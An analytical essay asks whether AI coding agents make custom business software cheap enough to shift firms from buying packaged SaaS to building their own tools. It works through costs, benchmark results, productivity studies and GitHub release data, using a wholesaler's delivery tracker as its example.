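# Does generative AI make custom business software cheap enough to change how firms adopt it?

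## Custom software, packaged software and the claim about cheap code

Custom software, also called bespoke software, is made for a single organisation. Packaged software is a product that a vendor sells to many customers. Businesses have used both since at least the 1960s, but they have shifted their spending towards packaged software because programs are expensive to write and nearly free to copy. AI systems that write, run and test code have now made programs much cheaper to write. Some programmers and AI executives therefore expect firms to make far more of their own tools, and a few expect them to stop renting many of the products they use today.

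### The terms, with one firm as the example

A plumbing-parts wholesaler with 80 employees might keep its accounts in a ledger program that thousands of other companies also use. Its sales staff might keep customer records in a web application that costs $50 a month per person, while its warehouse manager tracks late deliveries in a spreadsheet full of formulas that a former colleague wrote.

The ledger program and the sales application are both packaged software. *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (2000), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), defines prepackaged software as software that vendors sell or license in a standard form and that customers can use with little or no modification. The sales application is also software as a service (SaaS), meaning that the vendor runs the program and the customer rents access to it. Under the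 US standards agency's definition, in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), a SaaS customer manages none of the underlying servers, operating systems or storage, and at most adjusts some settings. The ledger is also the wholesaler's system of record, the authoritative store of its core data.

Only the spreadsheet belongs to the wholesaler alone. It is a small piece of custom software and, because only staff use it, an internal tool. An ordering page for the wholesaler's customers would also be custom software, but not an internal tool. BEA's statisticians use "custom" more narrowly, for programs that outside contractors write to a client's specification. They count programs that a firm's own employees write as "own-account" software, though these are also custom software in the ordinary sense.

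Suppose the wholesaler's spreadsheet can no longer handle delivery dates sent by forty suppliers in forty formats, and sales staff ring the warehouse all day to ask which orders will be late. The wholesaler can subscribe to a delivery-tracking product or build its own tool. This is the build-or-buy decision, which economists call make-or-buy. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) traces it to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist and answered that a firm does work itself when organising it inside costs less than buying it on the market. Oliver Williamson later added that the case for doing the work inside grows as the product becomes more specialised to one user, partly because a supplier can easily exploit a buyer that has committed to its specialised product. By that reasoning, the wholesaler should buy its ledger software, since bookkeeping is much the same everywhere,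 and consider more carefully whether to buy the tracking tool, which has to match how its own warehouse works.

Until recently the manager would soon have dropped the idea, because the wholesaler employs no programmers. A coding agent changes that part of the problem. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, defines coding agents as systems in which a large language model (an AI trained on vast amounts of text and code) writes code that other tools then run and test in a loop. The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that offers code for a person to paste somewhere. Given the spreadsheet and a folder of supplier emails, an agent would write a web page, load some data, hit an error where a supplier puts the month before the day, correct the code and run it again. The manager could ignore these steps and look only at the page.

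### Why buying became the default

A vendor that spends $5 million developing a product and sells it to 1,000 customers has to recover $5,000 from each. A wholesaler that wrote the same product for itself would pay the whole $5 million. This is the main reason packaged software exists. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, add that a subscription brings updates, support and a product that already works with other systems. A lone builder has to supply all of these. Vendors spread those costs across their customers too, along with the cost of meeting regulations.

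The packaged share of US software investment by business and government rose from about 8 percent in the 1970s to 26 percent in 1998, while the share for programs that organisations wrote for themselves fell from nearly 50 percent to 34 percent. Malo and colleagues, on a slightly different basis, put the shares at 49.6 and 13.3 percent in 2025. BEA estimated that the price of packaged software fell by about 10 percent a year on average between 1962 and 1998, and attributed the fall to economies of scale, as personal computers multiplied and each program sold more copies. Over roughly the same period, its price index for software that businesses wrote in-house rose by about 4 percent a year. The in-house index is weaker evidence than it looks, because BEA calculated it from employees' pay and other input costs and assumed that a firm gains no economies of scale from a program it writes once,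 for itself.

Programmers had a rule of thumb, which the software engineer Brandur Leach describes, that a company should build software only within its core domain. Building anything else meant large upfront costs, overrun schedules and endless distraction. Only very large companies could absorb the waste. Everyone else bought something that roughly fitted, or made do with spreadsheets and email. Buying software still left work that it didn't cover. The analyst Benedict Evans writes in *AI, tools and transformation* that the typical big American company has hundreds of pieces of software and is still full of repetitive tasks.

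### The claim

Geoffrey Litt, who researches software that its users can reshape, applied the claim to businesses within weeks of GPT-4's release. In *Malleable software in the age of LLMs*, Litt (2023) expected that ordinary computer users would soon be able to create small programs by describing them. He listed "Build don't buy" among the consequences, meaning that businesses would develop more software in-house because tailoring it had become cheap. His precedent was the spreadsheet, in which people who know finance but don't consider themselves programmers already build large models, with a more technical colleague adding the difficult formulas. Spreadsheets stop working for this purpose once the logic gets complicated enough, and Litt thought language models would raise that limit. He conceded that novices are more likely than professionals to miss a language model's mistakes, but answered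 that people already get by with buggy spreadsheets. He declined to predict how fast any of this would happen.

By January 2025 Litt had a sharper version, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Litt argued that the software industry developed programs centrally and distributed copies because it assumed code was expensive. If code becomes 100 times cheaper, he wrote, "Build-buy tradeoffs often flip", and people will own their tools instead of renting identical ones.

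The "often" deserves a calculation. At a hundredth of the cost, the wholesaler could write its own version of the $5 million product for $50,000, which is still ten times the $5,000 that each of the vendor's customers contributes. So for the whole product, buying wins even after a hundredfold fall. But the wholesaler does not need the whole product. Say it needs a fraction *s* of it, and assume (crudely) that the cost of writing software is proportional to its size. If the vendor has *N* customers and code becomes *r* times cheaper for the wholesaler, building costs less than the vendor's $5,000 share when

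*s* < *r* / *N*

which here means 100 / 1,000, or a tenth of the product. A delivery tracker for one warehouse could plausibly fit inside a tenth of a general logistics package.

This leaves out the vendor's own coding agents. If the vendor's costs also fall a hundredfold, each customer's share drops to $50, and the wholesaler again saves on development only if it needs less than a thousandth of the product. Some buyers would be content with that outcome. After five months of making his own software with AI, the journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote that he would rather have professional companies use AI to make better and cheaper products and sell them to him. The post has since been deleted, but Willison (2026) preserved it.

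Even so, sharing now saves each customer only $49,950, down from $4,995,000. If a tool that fits its warehouse exactly is worth $60,000 to the wholesaler, that is now a reason to build one, which it wasn't before. This seems to me the best case for Litt's position, though it counts only the cost of writing the code.

Steve Newman argues from his own experience that software is becoming nearly free to create, whatever vendors charge for it. He created Writely, the start-up that Google bought and turned into Google Docs, and now runs a non-profit on AI. The title of his Second Thoughts essay, *Software Too Cheap to Meter*, borrows a 1954 prediction about nuclear electricity, which Newman points out was wrong. His example is his spam folder. Gmail hid the address each message had gone to, scattered similar messages around the list, showed only 50 at a time and took several clicks to rescue a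 real one. Newman had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, build a page that fixed all four problems, which no company would have developed a product to do. The page took well under an hour of his time and saves him about three minutes a week, so it made up that time within 20 weeks.

Newman acknowledges that, when he wrote, agents could not yet produce large, complex applications on their own, and that putting a tool on a server and giving it access to data was still awkward for non-professionals. He also claims less than Litt does, since he expects bespoke apps to supplement products such as Gmail and Salesforce. His own example supports this, because the spam page is useless without his Gmail account and he cancelled no existing product after building it.

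Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells coding agents, made a stronger claim at Davos in January 2026. He said the idea that a program's cost must be spread across millions of users "may start to be false", as NewsX reported. When Anthropic released AI plug-ins for work such as sales and finance the next month, software companies lost about a trillion dollars in market value, according to Fortune (2026), and the press named the episode the "SaaSocalypse". The fall in share prices is evidence of what investors feared, but weak evidence of what customers had done.

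Sceptics accept that code is getting cheaper. Evans (2026), for example, expects any given program to cost an order of magnitude less to write. But they argue that the hard part is knowing that a tool is needed and what it should do. In *What you can't vibe code*, Brikman (2026) adds that nobody can generate maturity or maintenance, so firms will go on buying most of the software that matters. Klotz finds the SaaSocalypse story overstated for most kinds of business application.

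### Two predictions and the steps behind them

The claim could refer to two different changes. The first is in how firms obtain software. The wholesaler, for example, makes its own delivery tracker instead of subscribing to one. An AI agent writes the tracker, but the finished software may contain no AI. The second is that firms put AI itself to use faster. Suppose the wholesaler wants a language model to read suppliers' emails and update the expected dates. The model can already read the emails, but the wholesaler lacks software to fetch them, pass them to the model and write the answers into the order records, and no vendor sells exactly that.

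Newman ran into this with a later project, which he described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall* ("vibe coding" is slang for having an AI write software without reading the code). The tool watches his email, Slack and WhatsApp and shows him only the urgent messages. Handing each message to a language model took about one line of code, but collecting the messages from all those services was, in his words, "a big complicated mess". If the work divides the same way in firms, cheap custom software could speed up their use of AI even if they cancel no software subscriptions. However, Newman is one very experienced programmer working evenings and weekends, and a company's data is harder to access than his own inbox.

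For either change to happen, a series of things has to go right:

1. Code gets cheaper, so that an agent can write the delivery tracker for much less than a programmer would charge.
2. Finished tools get cheaper too, once someone has tested the tracker and connected it to the order records.
3. Building beats buying over the tool's whole life, counting hosting, checking, repairs and failures as well as the first version.
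4. Someone sees the problem. The warehouse manager has to recognise the phone calls as something software could remove, and then describe the right tool.
5. The firm allows the build, and lets a home-made program read its data.
6. Someone keeps the tool running after a supplier changes its email format or the manager leaves.
7. Purchases or use change: the wholesaler drops or forgoes a subscription, or starts using AI on work it did by hand.

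Most tools can fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If AI makes code as cheap as claimed, and four in five candidate tools get past each of the six remaining steps, only about 26 of every 100 would get through them all (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The four-in-five rate is invented. However, cheap agents may also help with later steps, such as repairs, and if attempts cost almost nothing, a firm can afford to make a great many.

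Malo and colleagues similarly split the argument into steps that can fail separately, and found that the capacity to build software has grown well ahead of any broad change in purchasing. They allow that purchasing may change later, or that maintenance, security, integration and trust may keep customers from switching.

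## How far the cost of writing code has fallen

In a coding agent, a program usually called a harness or scaffold connects the language model to its tools and runs it in a loop. If the wholesaler's warehouse manager asks for a page that lists late deliveries, the harness sends the model this request and a list of actions it can take, such as reading a file or running a program. The model replies with an action, perhaps opening the spreadsheet. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with the next action. The loop continues until the model replies that the page is finished or the run hits a limit on time or spending.

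Vendors charge for this by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the reading alone would cost about $80. Actual bills are lower because vendors discount text the model has already processed. Anthropic cut its charge for such text by 75 percent in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

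The loop replaces the hours a programmer spends typing, looking up how a library works, reading error messages and trying again, but not the time someone spends deciding what the page should show or judging whether it is right.

### What agents can write

The best-known measure of agents' ability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. They then run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the humans took. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the agent can complete,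 not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The largest estimate METR has published, for a model released in April 2026, is 17.4 hours, about 260 times as long. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading models since 2023 and found that the horizon doubled about every 129 days (95 percent interval, 102 to 154), or grew roughly sevenfold each year. At an 80 percent success rate, the April model's horizon is only 3.1 hours.

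The series ends with that model, and METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR (2026) had already noted in January that its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models failed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models had kept improving since April. Models have also become harder to measure.

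Even within its range, the horizon is based on cleaner work than most firms have. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one a freelancer could finish in two hours on the first day, and someone who knew the project might need less. An agent's failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a user may gain nothing by retrying a failed task.

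*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) covers less tidy work. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. METR's curve puts the April model at about the same success rate on tasks several times longer, though OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and the two sets of tasks have little in common.

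Vibe Code Bench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, is closer to the wholesaler's situation. A model receives a short written specification and has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to produce a complete web application. Other agents then test the application by carrying out workflows in a browser, as a user would. When *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) appeared in March, the best of 16 models passed 61.8 percent of the workflows. The models also differed far more in their ability to build whole applications than in their ability to make isolated changes. Two models 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench, an older test of fixes to existing programs, were 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench.

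By October, nine recent models that Malo and colleagues selected scored between 86 and 92 percent. These results come from version 1.1 of the test and a single shared harness, so they may not be fully comparable with the March result, but the change of set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Because the scores are averaged across applications, 92 percent could mean that every application has a small broken part, or that eleven in twelve work perfectly and one does nothing, a difference that would matter greatly to the wholesaler. Vals AI also prepares the environment in which the model builds, so the model avoids some set-up work that a customer would face, and the tests don't cover security or integration with other systems.

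A program can pass its tests and still be badly made, so Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asked whether the people who maintain a codebase would accept a model's change to it. The researchers work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. For the harder version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, however well it does on the others.

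Cognition designed the test around what users leave out of a request. It argues that models have become very good at following the long, careful specifications that most coding tests supply, but still struggle to infer what a user wants and to respect unwritten constraints. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the graders expect the agent to fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the October launch with 45.5 percent. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 17.7 percent, down from 44.2 percent on the test's previous version. In November Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in the company's comparison.

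Maintainers wouldn't necessarily reject half of Fable's work, because a solution that meets every blocking criterion can still lose marks on other items. If the headline score is a plain average over attempts, Fable must have met all the blocking criteria at least 49.1 percent of the time, and probably more often. The maintainers' standards may also be higher than a small firm needs for a page that six people use. But a warehouse manager will write a much vaguer request than an open-source developer, and has nobody to catch constraints the agent misses.

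### What a run costs

The price of a fixed level of coding ability has fallen fast. In December 2024, the cheapest run that solved at least 60 percent of the tasks in a benchmark from the makers of Aider, an open-source coding agent, cost $186.50. By August 2025 it cost $4.80, a 39-fold drop in eight months, as Malo and colleagues calculate. This is the closest the data come to the hundredfold fall that Litt imagined. But this is only the price of computing for one benchmark run, and a programmer's salary was usually a larger cost than computing.

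Users also tend to switch to better models as they appear, and the best models do more work on each task. Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less per token than its predecessor. Yet O'Shei (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that it generated 275 million tokens across the nine test suites of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, almost four times the median of competing systems. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. The index tests more than coding, so that figure is only a rough guide to what a coding job costs. METR has paid programmers $50 and $150 an hour in its trials, and at those rates $26.54 would buy about 32 and 11 minutes of a person's time, respectively.

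Small sums add up when people run agents all day. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than most programmers earn. OpenAI runs its own models and presumably pays much less than list price, and few firms have a use for so much computing, so the figure is better treated as an upper extreme than as a forecast of the wholesaler's spending.

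Some firms nevertheless find AI expensive to run. In a McKinsey survey of more than 1,700 people, reported by the trade publication CIO Dive, one in five said their organisation limits a range of AI uses because of operating costs. Twenty-eight percent said AI takes more than a tenth of their technology budget and that they expect the share to grow. These answers cover all kinds of AI, including chatbots. They are compatible with the Aider result, because a firm's bill depends on how much it uses as well as on the price. Michael Chui, a co-author of the McKinsey report, said that agents consume more computing than earlier tools did.

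### How much faster programmers work

Experiments have found that agents speed up programmers less, and less consistently, than we would expect if code were 39 times cheaper to write.

The first widely quoted figure came from GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot. GitHub had 95 developers build the same small web server in JavaScript, some of them with Copilot. Those with Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster, and less experienced developers gained most. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) calls this the most-repeated productivity number in the literature it covers. A later randomised trial followed 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company as they did their normal jobs. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), AI assistants made them 26 percent more productive on average, but senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. Both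 experiments took place before agents could run and correct code, and tested assistants that mostly completed code as the programmer typed.

METR's first trial, which used early 2025 tools, found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Sceptics still cite this result, but the tools are nearly two years old, and METR has since tried to replace it.

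From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the design with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI now took 18 percent less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less time for the 47 new recruits (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither saving is statistically distinguishable from zero.

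METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly as METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks excludes the largest time savings from the estimates. Developers also found it hard to record their hours when they worked on something else while an agent ran. This suggests that the real speed-up was larger than 18 percent for many participants, but the trial can't show how much larger.

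Asking people directly produces larger estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value would rise less than speed if people spent some of the saved time on tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. Both sets of estimates are probably too high, because METR had previously found that developers misjudge their own speed with AI, and METR's staff, who knew this, gave the lowest answers of any group.

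A smaller trial from July 2026 is more relevant to people who aren't professional programmers. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. They compared an agent that edited the students' code with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Among chatbot users, those who scored better on a web programming quiz also built better websites, but this wasn't true among agent users, because nearly all of them did well.

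The wholesaler would hope for that levelling, but these students averaged more than five years of coding experience and the warehouse manager has none. The agent ran GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so a current one would presumably do better on the website. However, the students who used the agent understood their code less well, and when they had to add features without it, they did little better than the others.

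The results of these experiments can't be combined into a single number. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, November 2026) counts 187 different markers of productivity across the research on coding assistants, of which a typical study uses five. It finds that the tools can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple conclusion independent of context. The results disagree partly because the Aider price covers only the model's work, whereas METR's trials time everything a developer does on a task, including reading the existing code, deciding what to change and checking the result. If those three activities take a third of the time and the agent does the rest instantly, the developer is only three times as fast.

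### A price for the delivery tracker

The same limit applies to the wholesaler. Suppose a freelance programmer would need 150 hours to write its delivery tracker, which would cost between $7,500 and $22,500 at METR's two hourly rates. To use an agent instead, the manager could divide the job into fifty three-hour pieces. METR's April 2026 model succeeds at tasks of about that length four times in five, so the agent would need about 63 attempts, costing roughly $1,700 at Fable's $26.54 each. If the manager's time is worth $50 an hour, and each piece takes an hour of describing what is wanted and looking at the result, that adds $2,500.

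The total is about $4,200, between a fifth and a half of what the programmer would charge. It is also less than the $5,000 that each customer contributed to the vendor's product in the earlier example, so on these assumptions the cheaper code changes the decision. The 150 hours and the manager's hour per piece are guesses. The assumption about retries may be the weakest, because GPT-5's pattern of results suggests that some pieces would fail every time, and the wholesaler has no programmer to take them over.

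Of the tracker's $4,200 cost, $2,500 is the manager's time, which would remain even if the model were free. For the tracker to cost a hundredth of even the more expensive programmer's fee, the total would have to fall to $225, which would cover four and a half hours of the manager's time if the model were free. That would take an agent that could build the whole tracker from a few loose sentences and identify what the manager forgot to mention. FrontierCode 2.0 tests this ability, and the best model scores 49.1 percent.

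The $4,200 covers only code that runs on the manager's screen. Nobody has yet checked its list of late deliveries against a month of real ones or connected it to the order records.

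## Why more code yields few more finished tools

Whoever checks the delivery tracker will probably find wrong dates, which somebody then has to trace and correct. Somebody also has to host the tracker where the sales staff can open it, and the staff have to use it instead of calling the warehouse.

Professional programmers go through similar stages, and GitHub, the dominant site for storing code, records them. A programmer writes lines of code in files and saves a group of related changes as a commit. A pull request asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project, which is stored in a repository. When the project is ready for users, the team publishes a release, a packaged copy with a version number. If AI sped up every stage equally, releases would rise as fast as lines of code.

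### What 100,000 developers shipped

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which they studied in 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, from 2025, edit files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents complete a task unattended and submit a pull request. The researchers dated each developer's first use from Microsoft's records and from traces that agents leave in public code, such as the instruction file Claude Code reads.

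They used a matched event study, pairing each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool but had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They compared how far each one's weekly output moved from its average over the preceding 11 weeks. They required the pull request because people tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so comparing adopters with idle developers would overstate the tool's effect. They went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI in private.

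Output jumped in the first weeks, as people experimented, so the researchers prefer the estimates for weeks 21 to 30:

| Increase after adoption | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Repositories worked on | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |
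| All three together | 1,628% | 290% | 179% | 148% | 53% | 31% |

The study's headline gains of 180 percent for commits, 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases are rounded from the bottom row. That row adds up estimates from groups made up mostly of different people, such as the autocomplete users of 2022 and the agent users of 2025. Its commit and release figures also aren't directly comparable, because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. Without those agents, the gains are 145 percent for commits and 31 percent for releases, which is still a large gap.

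Lines of code are the least reliable measure because agents write wordier code than people do, so part of the 741 percent increase is padding. Demirer and colleagues argue that verbosity can't explain why the increase is smaller for releases than for commits, and that autocomplete shows the same pattern even though its users accept or reject each suggestion.

The researchers counted the repositories a developer had recently worked on that published a release in a given week, so a team that ships once a month and packs twice as much into each release would show no gain. The estimates also vary widely between tools. Claude Code's users released 29 percent more, while the effects for Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent were close to zero. Most developers publish no releases, so these figures come from a small part of the sample.

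The commit figures suggest much larger gains than METR's trial, in which developers saved at most about a fifth of their time. One reason is that Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. Total output therefore rose by less than the average suggests.

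Adopters might also have become busier anyway. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while commits settled 23 percent higher after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs. Even if that 23 percent is an artefact of the method, most of the 109 percent increase for interactive agents remains.

### Why the gains shrink

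Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. For example, someone has to review the code, and someone has to decide that the reviewed changes are enough for a release. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, just as a second delivery van is no use without a second driver. At a high elasticity, more of one input can largely replace the other.

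The researchers put the elasticity at 0.25, which is close to the case of the vans. For a single stage, with equal weights on the two inputs, the model is

output = (0.5 × *X*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the AI-made input and *H* is human effort. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. The equal weights are chosen for illustration.

When *X* = *H* = 1, output is 1. Doubling *X* shrinks the first term from 0.5 to 0.0625, so the bracket falls to 0.5625 and output rises to 1.21. As *X* grows without limit, the first term disappears and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Doubling the code a reviewer receives therefore raises output by 21 percent, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26 percent.

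The weights that best fit the autocomplete data are 0.75 on the previous stage's output and 0.25 on human effort. Those weights lift the ceiling for one stage to 59 percent, but code has to pass through five stages after the writing, and each takes its cut. If AI multiplies the lines of code by *A* and helps with nothing else, the model implies that releases grow by a factor of

(1 − 0.75⁵ × (1 − *A*⁻³))^(−1/3)

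For autocomplete, *A* is 3.28 and the formula gives 9 percent more releases, compared with the 10 percent observed. Even with unlimited code, it gives at most 9.5 percent. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, so if the model is right, they already help with some of the later stages. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, which all rose much more than the autocomplete pattern predicts.

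The paper describes its model as highly stylised, and the fit rests on two parameters chosen to match five numbers. The model also holds human effort fixed at every stage, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic because a programmer who no longer types code has time to review it. In the equal-weights version, raising human effort (*H*) by half lifts the ceiling from 1.26 to 1.89.

In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. This amounts to raising *H* in the right places. The bottleneck is therefore partly a matter of how firms assign staff. Only firms that already employ programmers can reassign them, but they can do so without waiting for better models.

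### More apps, no more use

A released product can still fail to attract users. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four marketplaces. For three of them, they also measured how much people used each month's new products in their first three months.

Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New Android apps recovered slightly after declining for years, while releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not change. Yet total use of new apps and extensions did not rise in any of the three marketplaces where releases increased. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79 percent to 86 percent.

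The researchers offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have limited attention for new apps, however good they are.

They also conclude, too strongly, that the new apps aren't giving people a better choice of niche products, because the share that nobody uses has gone up. The number of apps people use can grow even while that share rises. Suppose Apple's store received 40,000 new apps a month before the rise and 80,000 at the end of 2025. Then the number that reached ten ratings rose by a third, from about 8,400 to 11,200, even though a smaller share of apps got that far. Flat total use counts against a large benefit, but a modest one for people with unusual needs would be hard to see in these figures.

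### Twelve applications in twelve days

The adopters in that study started using their tools by December 2025. A project from this autumn gives a better idea of what newer agents can do, though it is a single, extreme case. According to Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*, the software engineer Brandon Thomas, frustrated by Adobe's subscription costs and cancellation fees, used Claude Opus 5.5 to write free replacements for its apps.

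Malo and colleagues tracked the resulting Craft suite through its public records. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, its makers created 12 applications aimed at products including Photoshop, Premiere Pro, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. After 12 days the suite had 11,760 commits and 2.6 million lines of code. At least 61 percent of the commits listed an AI as co-author. The agents had written instructions to work autonomously and consult a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords.

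That is about 220,000 lines a day. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would get through 28,800, so the project would have needed eight full-time readers. People did help in other ways. More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems and 876 proposed changes.

The makers describe three of the applications as pre-alpha and the other nine as alpha. Their estimates of how close each one is to handling real work range from 38 percent for the AutoCAD replacement to 62 percent for the Illustrator one, with a median of 50 percent. The amount of code is a poor guide to these ratings. PhotoCraft, the Photoshop replacement, has the most code, at 443,000 lines, but is rated 45 percent, while WordCraft has about a third as much and is rated 60 percent. Some programs are harder to replace than others, and nobody outside the project has checked the percentages.

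PhotoCraft's developers used to rate it higher because they estimated progress by how many of Photoshop's features they had implemented, according to Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026). After people began using the program, the developers started to rate its readiness for professional work separately, and that rating was much lower. Popular AI's own tests suggest why. Simple image editing often worked well, but harder jobs exposed lag, missing behaviour and trouble with Photoshop's own files, especially complicated ones. A designer whose clients send such files can't use a program that damages them, however many features it has.

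Twelve days is a short time, and the makers never claimed to have finished. By November the project's home page, ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools*, listed seventeen applications, five of them added in about a month. The first ones still carried warnings, with PhotoCraft marked "early alpha" and VectorCraft, the Illustrator replacement, marked "in development".

The suite is also a harder test than most firms would set, because its goal is to replace whole products. A company that only crops photos for its catalogue could perhaps use PhotoCraft today, even at 45 percent readiness.

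### Getting the parts to run together

A typical business system combines pages that people see, a server that handles their requests, a database, a log-in system and rules about who may change what. Each part can be correct and the system can still fail to start.

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build such systems from scratch. The researchers took 30 open-source products, covering areas such as commerce, customer records and security, and wrote a requirements document for each, averaging 4,363 lines. The agent received the document, a list of answers to likely ambiguities and a computer with the necessary databases installed, and had to build and start the system without human help. The benchmark used 5,370 checks, each of which ran only if the checks it depended on had passed, since testing refunds, for example, is pointless if nobody can log in.

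The best result in May was 20.7 percent, from Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. In a closer look at 480 pieces of functionality from two agents, the system never ran stably in 63.5 percent of cases. In another 32.1 percent, it opened but lacked essential structure. Incomplete business rules were the main obstacle in only 3.8 percent.

Some agents stopped too early. In one set-up, GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 36 steps and seven minutes, apparently treating the task as finished, and scored 7.4 percent. MiniMax M2.7 took 279 steps but scored no higher, because it spent many of them on repairs that didn't work.

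SaaSBench's scores may make the code look worse than it is because of the order of the checks. One wrong database setting at the start hides everything the agent got right afterwards. A person could have told the agent within minutes that the server had never started, but SaaSBench forbids that help. The models it tested are also several releases old. The best score on Vibe Code Bench rose by about 30 points between March and October, so SaaSBench scores have probably risen too. The ranking of tasks by difficulty may stay accurate longer than the scores. Agents did worst on commerce and finance and on team tools such as shared calendars, where several users change the same records. The wholesaler's order records are in that group.

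### What carries over to an internal tool

Demirer and colleagues say their study covers neither enterprise software nor tools made only for internal use. They observed public code, and when they checked their method against GitHub's internal data for November 2025, they found that it had identified 24 percent of the people who used autonomous agents. Those people did 73 percent of their agent work where the researchers could see it, so the estimates describe them fairly well. The other three-quarters of users may well include most corporate programmers. The study also leaves out products such as Replit and Lovable, which let people who don't program, such as the warehouse manager, build applications.

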